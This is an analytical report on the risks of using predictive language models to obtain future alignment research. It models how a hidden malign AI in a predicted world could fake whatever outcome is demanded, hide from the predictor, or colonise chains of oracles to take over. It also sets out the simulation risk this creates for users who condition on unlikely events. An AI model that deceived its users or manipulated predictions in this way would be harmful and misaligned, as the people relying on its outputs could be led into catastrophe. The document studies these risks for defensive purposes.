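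During the 2019 contest, the commenter cousin_it proposed asking an oracle for the message that people would want to send back to themselves from a week ahead, then noticed a risk. People could chain oracles to pass messages back from further ahead, but an unfriendly AI at the far end could take over the chain. Cousin_it wrote that whenever the ranges of different oracles overlap, such messages can "colonize their way backwards from decades ahead", and suggested using only short-range oracles, and never using one while still within the range of another. This would need worldwide agreement, and the present would depend on people in the future keeping to the rule when they will be tempted to look a little further. Cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai thought this too sweeping, since under some probabilities an oracle might still be the best option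 available.

Predictive models can cause trouble even in a world with no malign AI, because a prediction can change the thing it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in a share price. People who trust the model sell, and the price falls. Training doesn't teach a model whether to take such effects into account, because its own predictions never influenced the historical text it learnt from. If it does take them into account, the most accurate prediction may be one that makes itself come true. The model might then favour worlds that are easy to predict, and because "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", these could be worlds where people have died.

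Conditioning on nobody reading the model's output may not be enough, because other predictors in that world might still act on a prediction that people would read it. A world where people ignore a powerful predictor is also a bit suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI at all, even a friendly one. That condition is much harder to meet at a late date. If powerful AI of any kind arrived at an invented rate of 8% a year, the chance of having it within five years would be 34%, compared with 10.5% for malign AI in the table.

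## Is the nearest date the safest one?

If every extra year gives somebody more time to build a malign AI, the obvious precaution is to ask for text from the very near future. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a simple way to make an AI author less likely. The user only has to pick a date, without inventing a ban or a war that holds back AI, and a date next month is not an improbable condition. In *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, Jermyn thought that a future fifty years away had a decent chance of containing a deceptive AI, but that a user could make that chance very small by choosing a close enough date.

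A near date doesn't make a prompt safe if the user asks for too much. If the prompt says that a full solution to alignment appears next year, the solution is still more likely to come from a scheming AI than from people.

Hubinger and colleagues argue against staying near the present. Moving the date closer gives people less time to finish a demanding piece of work, which could raise the probability of an AI author by more than the earlier date lowers it. They think the extreme case, asking for a solution that has appeared today, could be even more dangerous than predicting the future, because the most likely explanation may be that a malign AI already exists and has tricked everyone. A demand that people are unlikely to meet always raises the predictor's probability of a malign AI, so they expect predictors to start imitating malign superintelligences before any exist.

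A footnote qualifies the present-day case. Given a brilliant paper, the predictor may infer that the rest of the world is different too, for instance that alignment research as a whole is further along, which would make the paper less surprising. This limits how improbable it can get that a human wrote the paper, though nobody knows where the limit is.

### From the demand to the risk

How much a demand raises the risk depends on the natural share, n, and on the condition probability, c, which is the probability that the demand would be met in a natural world. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that in the other worlds, with a probability of about 1, a malign AI can work out what users will ask for and make it happen.

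Suppose, with invented numbers, that n is 0.9 and c is 0.05, and picture 1,000 predicted worlds. Of these, 900 are natural, and the thing demanded happens in 45 of them. The other 100 contain a malign AI, and it happens in all of those. The predictor has to write from one of the 145 worlds that fit the prompt, and 100 of them are malign, so the chance of a malign AI is 69%. In symbols:

P(malign) = (1 − n) ÷ (nc + 1 − n)

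The demand multiplies the odds of a malign AI by 1 ÷ c. Here c is one in twenty, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9.

The two groups of worlds are the same size when nc = 1 − n, or c = (1 − n) ÷ n. If c is lower, the text is more likely to come from a malign world than a natural one. This minimum is about 11% when n = 0.9. If n is one half or less, the minimum is 100% or more, so no demand is easy enough to make a natural world the more likely source.

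Hubinger and colleagues state a version of this rule for malign AI that may already exist. They say a user who conditions on anything less probable than the predictor's baseline, q0, should expect to get that AI's output. This is the same floor at a horizon of zero, where n is 1 − q0 and the floor is q0 ÷ (1 − q0), or almost exactly q0 when q0 is small. The floor rises at later dates because n falls.

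At the floor, the two explanations are only equally likely. At twice the floor, the chance of a malign AI is still one in three, so a cautious user would want to be far above the floor.

The size of the update depends on the predictor's estimate of c, not the user's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a user who conditions on a nuclear war, thinking it not very unlikely, when the model has an advanced theory of international politics that implies such a war is extremely unlikely. The update is then much larger than the user expected. Asking the predictor beforehand how likely the condition is guards against this. Under Lucassen and Hubinger's assumption, the answer should equal nc + 1 − n, the denominator of the fraction. Hubinger and colleagues think such checks would be much harder for an altered present than for the future.

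### A solution by year T

To see the effect of the date, suppose the prompt includes the claim that a solution to alignment has appeared by the requested date. As in the previous section, the invented inputs are a 1% chance that a malign AI exists today and a 2% chance each year that one arises. Suppose also that in a natural world people find a solution at a steady rate, after ten years on average, which makes c = 1 − e^(−0.1T).

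| Date | Chance of a solution in a natural world (c) | Floor for c | Chance of a malign AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38% |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 3.1% | 24% |
| 3 years | 26% | 7.3% | 22% |
| 5 years | 39% | 12% | 23% |
| 10 years | 63% | 24% | 27% |
| 20 years | 86% | 51% | 37% |

If the prompt didn't ask for a solution, the risk would rise from 1.5% at three months to 34% at twenty years. When the prompt does ask for one, the risk falls until a little before the third year and then rises. Asking for a solution by next month would give a risk of 59%.

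For the first few years the odds of a malign AI are roughly the malign share divided by c:

odds ≈ (0.01 + 0.02T) ÷ 0.1T = 0.1 ÷ T + 0.2

The 0.1 ÷ T comes from the AI that may already exist. It can fake a solution tomorrow as easily as in three years, but people need time to find a real one, so each month of delay makes it more likely that a solution came from people. The 0.2 comes from malign AIs that arise after today. They arrive at a fifth of the rate at which people find solutions, so they add about one fake for every five real solutions at any near date. Odds of 0.2 are a probability of about 17%, and the risk is at least that high whichever date the user picks.

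The approximation stops working at later dates because c can't go above 100%. Between the tenth and twentieth years, c rises from 63% to 86%, so people have little left to gain, while the share of malign worlds rises from 19% to 34%.

In this example, the left side of the U depends entirely on the 1% probability that a malign AI already exists. If the predictor assigned no probability to that, the risk would start at 17% and rise to 21% at five years and 37% at twenty, so the nearest date would be the safest. Whether Hubinger and colleagues' objection holds here therefore depends on whether the predictor assigns a non-negligible probability to a hidden AI.

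Assuming a steady rate of discovery makes near dates look safer, though, because it gives people the same chance of finding a solution in the first month as in any other. That would fit a solution that needed only one lucky idea, but early success is less likely when discoveries must come one after another. If a solution needs two such discoveries, each taking five years on average, the total is still ten years on average, but the chance of having both within a year is only 1.8%. The risk at one year then rises from 24% to 64%, and it would be 54% even with no hidden AI.

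### Choosing the date and the demand together

The lowest point of the curve depends on the demand. The next table uses the same malign AIs with two other demands, one for a modest result that people would reach at a steady rate after one year on average, and one for the solution that needs two discoveries.

| Date | Modest result | Solution in two discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 93% |
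| 1 year | 5% | 64% |
| 3 years | 7% | 38% |
| 5 years | 11% | 31% |
| 10 years | 19% | 28% |
| 20 years | 34% | 36% |

The safest date for the modest result is about ten months away, with a risk just under 5%. For the solution in two discoveries, it is about nine years away, with a risk of 28%. A user who chose one year for both, to be cautious, would be close to the safest date for the first but about eight years too early for the second.

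A later date lowers the risk only if it multiplies c by more than it multiplies the floor. In the first table, going from one year to three multiplies c by 2.7 and the floor by 2.4, so the risk falls. Going from three years to five multiplies c by 1.5 and the floor by 1.6, so the risk rises.

However, choosing the best date lowers the risk for the two-discovery solution less than asking for a smaller result would. The lowest figure in that solution's column is 28%, while the figure for the modest result stays below 8% for the first three years. Anyone who wants to stay near the present should therefore ask for something people might well have done by then. The capability elicitation frontier is another reason to ask for less.

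Lucassen and Hubinger suggest keeping conditions as broad as possible. They find specific details useful while planning, because it's easier to estimate the chances of a definite story, but putting those details in the prompt makes the condition less likely. They also point out that people in the predicted world only have to write the solution down, not use it. Adding to the prompt that governments have adopted the solution makes the condition depend on a second unlikely event, which is unnecessary.

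This is a problem for adding endorsements, the usual way to rule out jokes and bad research. Lucassen and Hubinger give the example of a paper that three named experts have approved with high confidence. Suppose that one natural paper in four would get such approval, and that a malign AI can always get it. For the modest result at one year, adding the approval raises the chance of a malign AI from 5% to 16%. It also makes a confused human author less likely, so the user has to decide which of the two to worry about.

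Keeping only a model's best outputs has the same effect as conditioning on their quality, even if the prompt doesn't mention quality. Suppose a user asks for next year's forum with no other condition, generates many pages, and keeps only those as good as the best 5% of natural pages. If a malign AI can always write a page that good, the chance that a kept page comes from one is 38%, compared with 3% for a page taken at random. Jermyn's request for the forum five years ahead therefore avoids the problem of unlikely conditions only if readers don't select among the pages, and anyone who wants useful research would.

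### Does the malign AI know what to fake?

All of these figures assume that a malign AI always meets the demand. In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn wrote that he was struck by how much work this assumption does. If the AI has to guess what users will condition on, and guesses right with probability p, then only that fraction of the malign worlds fits the prompt:

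P(malign) = p(1 − n) ÷ (nc + p(1 − n))

With n = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the risk was 69%, but it falls to 18% if p is 0.1. If p is below c, the demand is evidence against a malign AI. At p = 0.01, for example, the risk is about 2%, lower than the 10% it would be with no demand.

Jermyn thought users could keep p low by thinking of ten equally helpful conditions and picking one at random, so that the AI would have at most a one in ten chance of guessing it. He imagined that any of a thousand weather patterns might push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction, and that users could choose one at random.

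Lucassen replied with an example in which four events would each help and each has a natural probability of one in four. The events must be mutually exclusive, because otherwise the AI could make all four happen. If the user picks one at random, the AI guesses it one time in four, which matches its natural probability, so the update disappears. But the four events together cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway, and the user would have got the same help by demanding nothing.

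He then lowered each event's probability to one in eight. This doubles the odds of a malign AI, since the AI's one-in-four chance is twice the natural one in eight. The statement "one of my four events happens" has a natural probability of one half, and conditioning on it also doubles the odds. With n at 0.9, the risk is 18% either way, compared with 47% if the user names a single event that the AI can predict.

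The same holds for any number of such events. With k of them, each with natural probability x, random choice multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ kx, and so does conditioning on "one of the k". Choosing at random therefore has the same effect as a weaker condition, which could be used directly. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that one should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen agreed, but he wanted to prove something more rigorous before giving up on randomising, in case it helps in more complicated situations.

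His reply covers users who randomise, but not malign AIs that fail to meet the demand because they don't know that predictors have users, or don't care. The p in the formula is an average over all the malign AIs to which the predictor assigns some probability. If nine out of ten of them would never fake a solution, p is 0.1 even if no user randomises. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that the floor falls accordingly if the AI is less likely to meet the condition.

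A low p greatly reduces the risk. With p at 0.1, the chances in the first table drop to 6% at three months, 3% at one, three and five years, 4% at ten and 6% at twenty. But if p is the same at every date, it multiplies the odds by the same amount throughout, so the safest date is still a little under three years away. Somebody who thinks malign AIs would mostly ignore predictors has a good reason to accept a more ambitious demand, but that belief alone doesn't justify changing the date.

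It's also hard to believe that p is very low for the demand people most want to make. An AI that writes for the users of predictors can easily guess that they will want a solution to alignment. Adding an obscure detail wouldn't help. If the prompt mentions rain in Toronto on a certain day, and the AI neither knows nor cares about it, it rains there as often in the AI's world as in a natural one, so the detail cancels out. To lower p, the user needs something helpful that the AI would try to fake and get wrong.

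### Do unlikely worlds really favour a hidden AI?

Some people who discussed Jermyn's first post, *Conditioning Generative Models*, doubted that an unlikely world is evidence of an AI. One question was how people living under the post's two-thousand-year ban on machine-learning research could also avoid running predictors. One participant guessed that these people would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which would be strange but wouldn't stop them from solving alignment. Another thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was "sending the world through a bunch of weird dances" so that we would simulate it and let it into our world.

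The second participant's reason was that "the solomonoff prior is malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that the Solomonoff prior gives a probability to any string of symbols by considering every computer program that could print the string and giving more weight to shorter programs. The worry, which goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that some short programs describe whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who might choose what to print to influence whoever relies on the prior.

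The reply was that a language model doesn't have this prior. It learns what is likely from an enormous amount of text, and there is no obvious reason why it should rate things with short descriptions as more likely than things that tend to happen. The person replying also asked why an AI behind the scenes should be more likely than humans who happened to do something weird.

The formula gives part of the answer. Humans happen to ban computers with a small probability, c, while an AI that wants us to see such a world brings it about on purpose. This reasoning doesn't depend on a preference for short programs. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* similarly holds that Christiano's argument depends little on the Solomonoff prior and that a simpler, more general argument can replace it.

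But purpose only favors the AI explanation if the predictor already considered such an AI possible. Suppose the user conditions on an event today that has a natural probability of one in a thousand. If the predictor's baseline probability of a malign AI is 1%, conditioning raises it to 91%. If the baseline is one in a million, it rises only to 0.1%, and the religion is by far the better guess. A model that learns its expectations from text could have a very low baseline, since no hidden AI has yet been found running the world, or a high one, since it can't rule out secret systems at AI companies.

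The participant who worried about weird dances also argued more generally for predicting only worlds that are decently probable given the present. We assume that our own world is safe. A future that is quite likely given today's world gets most of its probability from our world, so it is probably safe too. A very unlikely future gets more of its probability from other pasts, and the participant wouldn't have been surprised if those were almost always dangerous. One can accept the participant's rule without settling the baseline. With a baseline of 1%, and leaving aside AIs that arise later, a demand with a natural probability of one in five carries a risk of about 5%. The risk is lower if the baseline is lower.

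## How much of the risk is worth taking?

A 5% risk of reading a malign AI's text is not worth taking for people who would probably have solved alignment without a predictor, but it may be worth taking for people who would probably have failed. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore compare the danger of using a predictor with the danger of not using one.

Lucassen and Hubinger count two ways to fail without a predictor. In a timeout, nobody has a working solution to alignment when artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) arrives. In a downside failure, people build an AGI themselves to head off the danger, and it kills them. Using a predictor adds simulation risk, the chance that a prediction comes from a malign world. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a single such prediction is enough to lose everything.

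Simulation risk is close to zero because nobody relies on such predictions yet, and one proposal is to accept more of it in order to reduce other risks. As an invented example, suppose timeout risk is 60% and the other risks are zero, so the chance of success is 40%. If using predictions cut timeout risk to 40% but raised simulation risk to 20%, the chance of success would be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Trading 30 points instead of 20 would give 49%, and trading more than that would lower it again. The trade helps at first because a malign prediction does no extra harm in cases where people would have run out of time anyway.

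### Carrying out a plan or predicting its result

Suppose a group has a plan for solving alignment, such as an international research programme, that would work with probability c. The group can carry out the plan, or it can give a predictor evidence that the plan worked and copy the solution from the papers the predictor writes. Lucassen and Hubinger assume the copied solution works if the predicted world is natural.

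With n = 0.9 and c = 0.1, 900 of every 1,000 predicted worlds are natural. The plan works in 90 of these and fails in 810. In the other 100 worlds, a malign AI makes it look as if the plan worked. As before, the group assumes its own world is natural, so carrying out the plan succeeds in 90 cases out of 900, or 10%. The predictor leaves out the 810 failures because they don't fit the prompt, and writes from one of the remaining 190 worlds. Predicting therefore succeeds in 90 cases out of 190, or 47%.

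Prediction gets rid of the natural worlds where the plan fails and takes on the malign worlds instead. It pays when the failures outnumber the malign worlds:

n(1 − c) > 1 − n

which rearranges to

c < 2 − 1/n

At n = 0.9, the group should predict any plan whose chance of success is below 89% and carry out any plan with a better chance. If n is below one half, no plan is worth predicting, because the malign worlds outnumber all the natural ones, including those where the plan fails.

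The table shows the chance of success from predicting, for plans with different chances of working.

| Chance if the group carries out the plan (c) | Predicting, n = 0.9 | Predicting, n = 0.6 | Predicting, n = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 13% | 6% |
| 50% | 82% | 43% | 25% |
| 90% | 89% | 57% | 38% |

Long shots gain the most. At n = 0.9, prediction multiplies a very small c by almost nine, the ratio of natural to malign worlds. But 8.3% is still a poor chance, and a group with a better plan should use that one. Lucassen and Hubinger give a rule for this case, which is never to condition on an event less probable than

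odds that a malign AI exists × odds that the other strategy succeeds

At n = 0.9 the odds of a malign AI are 1 to 9. If the other strategy has a 50% chance of working, the limit is 11%, as in the previous section. It is 2.8% if that chance is 20%, and 44% if it is 80%. At the limit, a prediction is no better than the alternative even if every natural solution works, so they advise staying well above it. As a group makes progress, its chance of finishing without further help improves and the limit rises, so at some point it should stop making predictions.

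The largest c at which a prediction is worth making falls as the horizon, n, grows. With the earlier inputs of a 1% chance of a malign AI today and a 2% chance for each further year, the largest c is 97% at one year, 88% at five, 76% at ten and 49% at twenty, and it reaches zero after 34 years.

All of this assumes that every malign AI would fake the result. If only one in ten would, prediction can be worthwhile for any n above 9%, instead of only above one half.

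The plan's chance of success can also differ between the two cases, because predicted researchers only have to write a solution down. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an all-out nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. The survivors might be unable to use what they learnt, but people in our world could. Political plans can be harder to transfer. If a plan's value lies in a treaty, predicting the treaty doesn't create one in the real world. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest recovering text that preserves some of the plan's value, such as a manual for the policy work that succeeded.

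### A plan in two steps

Lucassen and Hubinger extend the comparison to a plan with an easy step, which works with probability 0.9, and a hard step, which works with probability 0.1. The plan needs both. If n is 0.9 for every prediction, the group has these options:

| What the group does | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts both steps in one run | 0.081 ÷ 0.181 | 45% |
| Carries out the easy step and predicts the hard one | 0.9 × 0.474 | 43% |
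| Predicts each step in its own run | 0.890 × 0.474 | 42% |
| Carries out both steps | 0.9 × 0.1 | 9% |
| Predicts the easy step and carries out the hard one | 0.890 × 0.1 | 9% |

The hard step explains the large gap, because predicting it raises its chance of success from 10% to 47%. The easy step makes little difference. Its 90% chance of success is just above the break-even of 89%, so predicting it in a separate run is slightly worse than carrying it out.

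On these formulas, a group that is going to predict the hard step anyway always does better to add the easy step to the same prompt than to do it by hand. Out of every 1,000 worlds, a prompt that demands only the hard step leaves 90 natural ones and 100 malign ones, a 47% chance of a natural world. Demanding the easy step as well removes nine of the natural worlds, which lowers the chance to 45% (81 out of 181). Doing the easy step by hand would instead lose a tenth of the successes, which lowers the chance of success to about 43%.

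When there are two hard steps, using separate runs exposes the group to the malign worlds twice, but both unlikely steps no longer have to happen in the same world. One run beats two if the chances of the steps add up to more than 2 − 1/n, the same threshold as before. Here they add up to 1, which is above 0.889. If each step had a chance of 0.1, they would add up to only 0.2, and two runs would succeed 22% of the time, compared with 8% for one. The figures for separate runs assume that the risks in each run are independent. If the risks are correlated, separate runs do better than this.

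Splitting the work can become the better choice when a single run would have to predict further ahead. Suppose each step takes five years, so that a run with both steps has to reach ten years ahead. With the 1% and 2% inputs, n is 0.89 at five years and 0.81 at ten. Predicting both steps in one run then succeeds 28% of the time, and two five-year runs succeed 41% of the time. The two runs only have this advantage if the steps can be done in parallel, because pasting the first result into the second prompt makes that prompt much less likely. Lucassen and Hubinger advise fitting as much work as possible into each run before the chance of an AGI arising in the predicted world becomes serious.

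### A race between two dates

Much of the danger in plans like these depends on timing. Lucassen and Hubinger illustrate this with a group that expects, on average, to solve alignment in 35 years and expects somebody to build AGI in 25. Each forecast follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years, so about two thirds of the probability lies within 5 years of its average.

The gap between the two dates also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 years. The group wins the race if the gap is below zero, and the chance of that is 8%. If predictions bring the alignment date forward by five years, the mean gap is 5 years and the chance is 24%. Suppose the predictions that achieve this carry a total simulation risk of s. The group breaks even when

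0.24 × (1 − s) = 0.08

which gives s = 67%, using the unrounded chances. The group could accept a two-in-three chance of losing everything to a malign prediction and be no worse off, since it was going to lose eleven races out of twelve.

Further speed-ups justify less risk:

| Total speed-up | Chance of winning the race | Most extra risk worth taking for the last five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – |
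| 5 years | 24% | 67% |
| 10 years | 50% | 52% |
| 15 years | 76% | 34% |
| 20 years | 92% | 17% |

The 67% is the combined risk of all the predictions the group makes to gain the five years. If the group needs ten independent runs, each can carry a risk of only about 10%.

This result depends heavily on the narrow forecasts, and few people can forecast either date to within five years. If both standard deviations were 10 years, the group would have a 24% chance without predictions and 36% with them, and the break-even risk would halve to 34%.

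The example also compares prediction with doing nothing, but the group could use the same model differently, for instance as an ordinary assistant for code and experiments. If that alone gained three years with no simulation risk, predictions would add only the remaining two, and the break-even would fall to 33%.

The AGI date may also move. Hubinger and colleagues expect powerful predictive models to shorten AI timelines quickly, since people can ask them for capabilities research as easily as for safety research. If the group's predictions brought AGI forward by two years, its chance would be 16% instead of 24%, and it should accept a risk of at most 51%. If AGI instead came sooner simply because the model existed, whatever the group did with it, the group would start from a worse position and have a reason to take more risk.

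The forecast of AGI in 25 years also limits the simulation risk, if the predictor agrees with it. The chance of an AGI would then be less than one in ten thousand within five years and about 2% within fifteen. A request five years ahead would carry almost no risk, except from an AI that already exists, so this group should look a good deal further ahead. A group that expected AGI in six years could not look nearly as far ahead at the same risk.

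### A rule for the date

A simple rule, which doesn't come from the literature, shows how these considerations fix a date. Suppose each year ahead is worth one unit if the predicted world is natural, a malign output costs L units, and malign AIs arise at a constant rate h. Then

expected value = T × e^(−hT) − L × (1 − e^(−hT))

where e^(−hT) is the chance that no malign AI has arisen by year T. Moving the date a year later gains about one unit. But with probability h the year brings a malign AI, and the user then loses the T units already in hand and L more. The extra year is worth it as long as h × (T + L) is less than 1, so the best date is

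T = 1/h − L

At h = 5% and L = 10, this gives 20 − 10, or ten years. At h = 20% and L = 5, it gives zero. The first year would gain one unit but carry a 20% chance of losing five, for a net expected gain of zero, and every later year is worse. A negative answer also means that the user shouldn't ask about the future.

L depends on how likely people are to succeed without the prediction. Suppose they have a 20% chance, and each year of predicted research adds two percentage points. A malign output would eliminate that 20% chance, which equals the gain from ten years of research, so L is 10. If they had a 90% chance and each year added half a point, L would be 180, and asking for any future text would make sense only if h were below about 0.6% a year. If they were certain to succeed, research could not improve their chance, so L would be infinite.

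Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading a malign superintelligence's output is "always fatal". Even so, L is finite. A fatal output reduces the chance of success to zero, so the loss is whatever that chance was before. L might be somewhat larger, since a disaster now is worse than the same disaster in 25 years, but it still wouldn't be infinite. If it were, nobody should ever run a predictor, because the chance that a malign AI already exists is never quite zero. Lucassen and Hubinger make the same assumption and still recommend taking some simulation risk.

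The rule's answer is fragile, as the example with a 20% starting chance and two points a year shows:

| Horizon | Chance of success if h = 5% | Chance of success if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 20% | 20% |
| 5 years | 23% | 18% |
| 10 years | 24% | 15% |
| 20 years | 22% | 8% |

The best date, ten years ahead, raises the chance of success by about four points but carries a 39% chance of a malign output. Five years gives most of that gain with a 22% chance of a malign output. If h is really 10%, the best date is zero, and a ten-year request does substantial harm. A user who isn't sure of h should therefore pick a date much earlier than the rule gives.

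Predictions become less accurate further ahead, which also favors a nearer date. In the 5% case, the best date drops from ten years to about four if each year is worth 90% of the previous one, and to two if it is worth 70%. The rule also leaves out the baseline, q0. Including it doesn't change which date is best, since it lowers the natural share at every date by the same proportion, but a baseline above about 18% makes even the ten-year request worse than no request.

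Other people's behaviour affects L too. Hubinger and colleagues worry about less careful users, such as a team member who asks about their great-grandchildren or future share prices. If this cut everyone's chance of success from 20% to 10%, L would fall from 10 to 5, and a careful user following the rule would look fifteen years ahead. Each user would then have a reason to take more risk because others were taking it, even though a malign output read by any of them could be fatal to all. The rule makes sense for one group acting alone, but it would be a bad policy for everyone to follow.

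### Is the method safe only where nobody needs it?

This report has so far treated the chance of a malign AI in the prediction and the chance of failure in the real world as separate. Hubinger and colleagues object that they may be the same. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in the future, predicting the future is safe, but people were going to be fine anyway. If misaligned AIs are likely, people need help, but the model will probably be predicting text that those AIs wrote. The paper concludes that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe", and that conditioning doesn't reduce the overall risk unless it gets around this problem.

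To illustrate the objection, suppose that the future is equally likely to be safe or taken over by a malign AI, and that the predictor correctly predicts which, but its users don't know. In the safe case, the predictor writes honest research that isn't needed. In the other case, it writes what the malign AI would write. Using the predictor therefore leaves the chance of a good outcome at 50%.

This also shows a weakness in the race example, which treated simulation risk as independent of who would have won. If malign predictions come mainly in worlds where the group was going to lose, they do less harm than the calculation suggests, because the group had little to lose there. But the group also gets little help in those worlds, which are the ones where a speed-up matters.

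One answer is that the risk depends on how far ahead the request reaches, because a prediction that stops before a malign AI arrives leaves it out. Jermyn relied on this when he told readers who were worried about his five-year request to ask for less. Suppose that a malign AGI will certainly arrive in year 25 and that people would solve alignment in year 35. If a request T years ahead gives them T years of progress at once, T must be at least 10 for them to finish in time, and less than 25 for the predicted text to come from before the AGI arrives. Any T in that range would save them, even though they would lose without the request.

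In general, such a window exists if alignment would take less than twice as long as AGI. If AGI is five years away and alignment thirty, the users need 25 years of progress and can safely ask for only five. The window also shrinks if a predicted year is worth less than a real one. If it is worth half as much, a request in the first example must reach at least 20 years ahead, and no window exists once alignment takes more than one and a half times as long as AGI. A short horizon therefore answers the objection when AGI is distant and alignment would come only slightly later, but it does little when AGI is close and alignment is much further away, which is when users most need help.

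The other answer is to condition on events that make the predicted world safer than ours. Jermyn's example is a US ban on exporting machine-learning chip designs. Companies mostly design these chips in the United States and have them made abroad, so he thought a ban would set manufacturing back by a few years while new factories were built. He considered this a mild condition, given the country's history of protectionist policies. Hubinger and colleagues add a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing power, and an AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse.

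Whether conditioning helps depends on how likely the condition is. Suppose we request text from ten years ahead, with a 1% chance that a malign AI already exists and a 5% annual chance that one arises. With no condition, the chance of a malign AI by then is 40%. Suppose also that a ban next year would cut the annual chance to 1%, but that an existing malign AI could fake the ban. If the predictor assigns a real ban a 20% probability, conditioning on a ban lowers the risk to 14%. At 2%, the risk stays at 40%, because the chance that the ban is fake cancels the benefit. At 1%, conditioning raises the risk to 55%.

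In the 20% case the objection no longer holds. The real world still has a 40% chance of a malign AI within ten years, but its people can read research from a world where the chance is 14%. They still have to use that research before their own AI arrives. It may also suit their situation less well, because researchers in the other world would be short of chips and have weaker AI systems to study. This matters little for a theoretical result, but more for an experiment on the newest models.

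Hubinger and colleagues also consider leaving AI in the predicted world and conditioning on people building it well, for instance on every major company using a method that the user thinks is safer. They say a user might do this instead of simply building AI that way because the condition can include more cooperation, openness and testing than the real world is likely to provide. If the predictor is uncertain whether a method works, conditioning on news of its success raises the probability that it does. But if the predictor is already sure that the method fails, the same news becomes evidence of a mistake or manipulation. They would use such conditions mainly as a backstop, in case a condition meant to exclude AI doesn't succeed, because they don't think anyone yet has a good enough idea of how to align powerful AI agents.

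## Can more research be had without a later date?

A user who has settled on a short horizon can still run the predictor more than once. Ten runs that each reach one year ahead could cover ten parts of a problem, and none would go far enough for a malign AI to be likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this as a way to partly make up for the short horizon. It only works for research that people could do in parallel.

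The runs also need different subjects. Ten requests for next year's Alignment Forum would produce most of the same ideas several times. So each prompt has to assign the predicted researchers one part of the problem, and somebody has to divide the problem up first. Hubinger and colleagues would leave some of that division to the predictor too, by conditioning on somebody having found a promising way to break alignment research into pieces.

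### How many runs before one goes wrong

If each run independently has a probability p of coming from a malign world, Hubinger and colleagues estimate that a user can make roughly 1/p runs before expecting one to be malign. With a 3% risk per run, that is about 33 runs.

This limit is very loose for anyone who thinks, as they mostly do, that a single malign output is fatal. By the 33rd run, the chance of at least one malign output is 63%. A user who wants to keep the total risk under 10% has to stop after three runs.

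Shortening each run has limited benefit. With the earlier 1% baseline and 2% hazard rate, a run one month ahead has a 1.2% risk, most of it from AI that may already exist. Even at a horizon of zero, the limit would be 100 runs.

Five short runs may also be riskier than one long one. The table compares five independent one-year runs with a single five-year run, using invented inputs and prompts that contain only a date.

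| Baseline (q0) | Hazard rate (h) in years 1 to 5 | Five one-year runs | One five-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% every year | 14% | 10.5% |
| 0% | 2% every year | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 0% | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% | 7.3% | 16% |

If the hazard rate is constant and no malign AI exists today, five one-year runs are exactly as risky as one five-year run. Any baseline chance that a malign AI already exists adds more risk to the short runs, because they face that chance five times and the long run faces it once. The short runs do better when most of the danger lies in later years, which they never reach. With the rising hazard rates in the table, they remain safer as long as the baseline is below about 3.3%.

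Requesting a particular subject makes each run riskier. Suppose that in a natural world researchers would spend the year on that subject with probability one half, and that a malign AI can always arrange it. With the constant 2% hazard rate and the 1% baseline, the risk of a one-year run rises from 3% to 5.8%, and five such runs have a total risk of 26%. It is therefore safer to choose subjects that people were quite likely to work on anyway.

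### Runs that fail together

The 1/p limit assumes that runs are independent. Given the predictor's probabilities, they are, since each run is a new draw from them. But the users don't know those probabilities, and Lucassen and Hubinger explain in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* that this makes the runs correlated from the users' point of view. If the model has answered one way once, they should expect it to answer that way again.

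Suppose the users think any single run has a 5% chance of being malign. They could think so for quite different reasons, and the reason matters a great deal after twenty runs.

| What the users believe about the predictor | Risk of 1 run | Risk of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that it is certain of a malign world, otherwise certain of a natural one | 5% | 5% |
| 10% chance that it puts the risk at one half, otherwise at zero | 5% | 10% |
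| 50% chance that it puts the risk at 10%, otherwise at zero | 5% | 44% |
| It definitely puts the risk at 5% | 5% | 64% |

In the top row, the predictor has worked out whether the world it predicts contains a malign AI, and only the users are unsure. Either every sample is malign or none is, so a thousand runs would be as risky as one. Hubinger and colleagues use this case to show how correlation can remove the limit. In the bottom row, the predictor itself is unsure, and each run carries a separate 5% risk.

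A very well-informed predictor should be closer to the top of the table than the bottom, but Lucassen and Hubinger think a malign AI could prevent this. They assume that the predictor gets its information about the world only from the internet, so an AI that hides there leaves the predictor unsure whether the AI exists. Hiding doesn't lower the average probability that the predictor gives to such an AI, so the AI loses nothing by it. But it moves the users down the table, where the total risk over twenty runs could rise from 5% to as much as 64%.

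An AI that has to bring about whatever the prompt demands can't hide perfectly, because it must act on the world and its actions may leave traces. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how much the predictor could learn from these traces. If the predictor relies on them, runs with only a date in the prompt may be the least correlated, since an AI with nothing to fake can stay completely hidden.

### Taking a vote

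Hubinger and colleagues mention voting as another safeguard. The user runs nearly the same prompt several times and keeps the answer that most runs agree on. If each run has a 10.5% risk of being malign, as in the five-year example, and the runs are independent, the chance that most of them are malign is 3.1% with three runs and 1% with five.

If the runs are fully correlated, the vote is always unanimous and the risk stays at 10.5%. Voting therefore helps when doing many runs is most dangerous, but not when it is safe.

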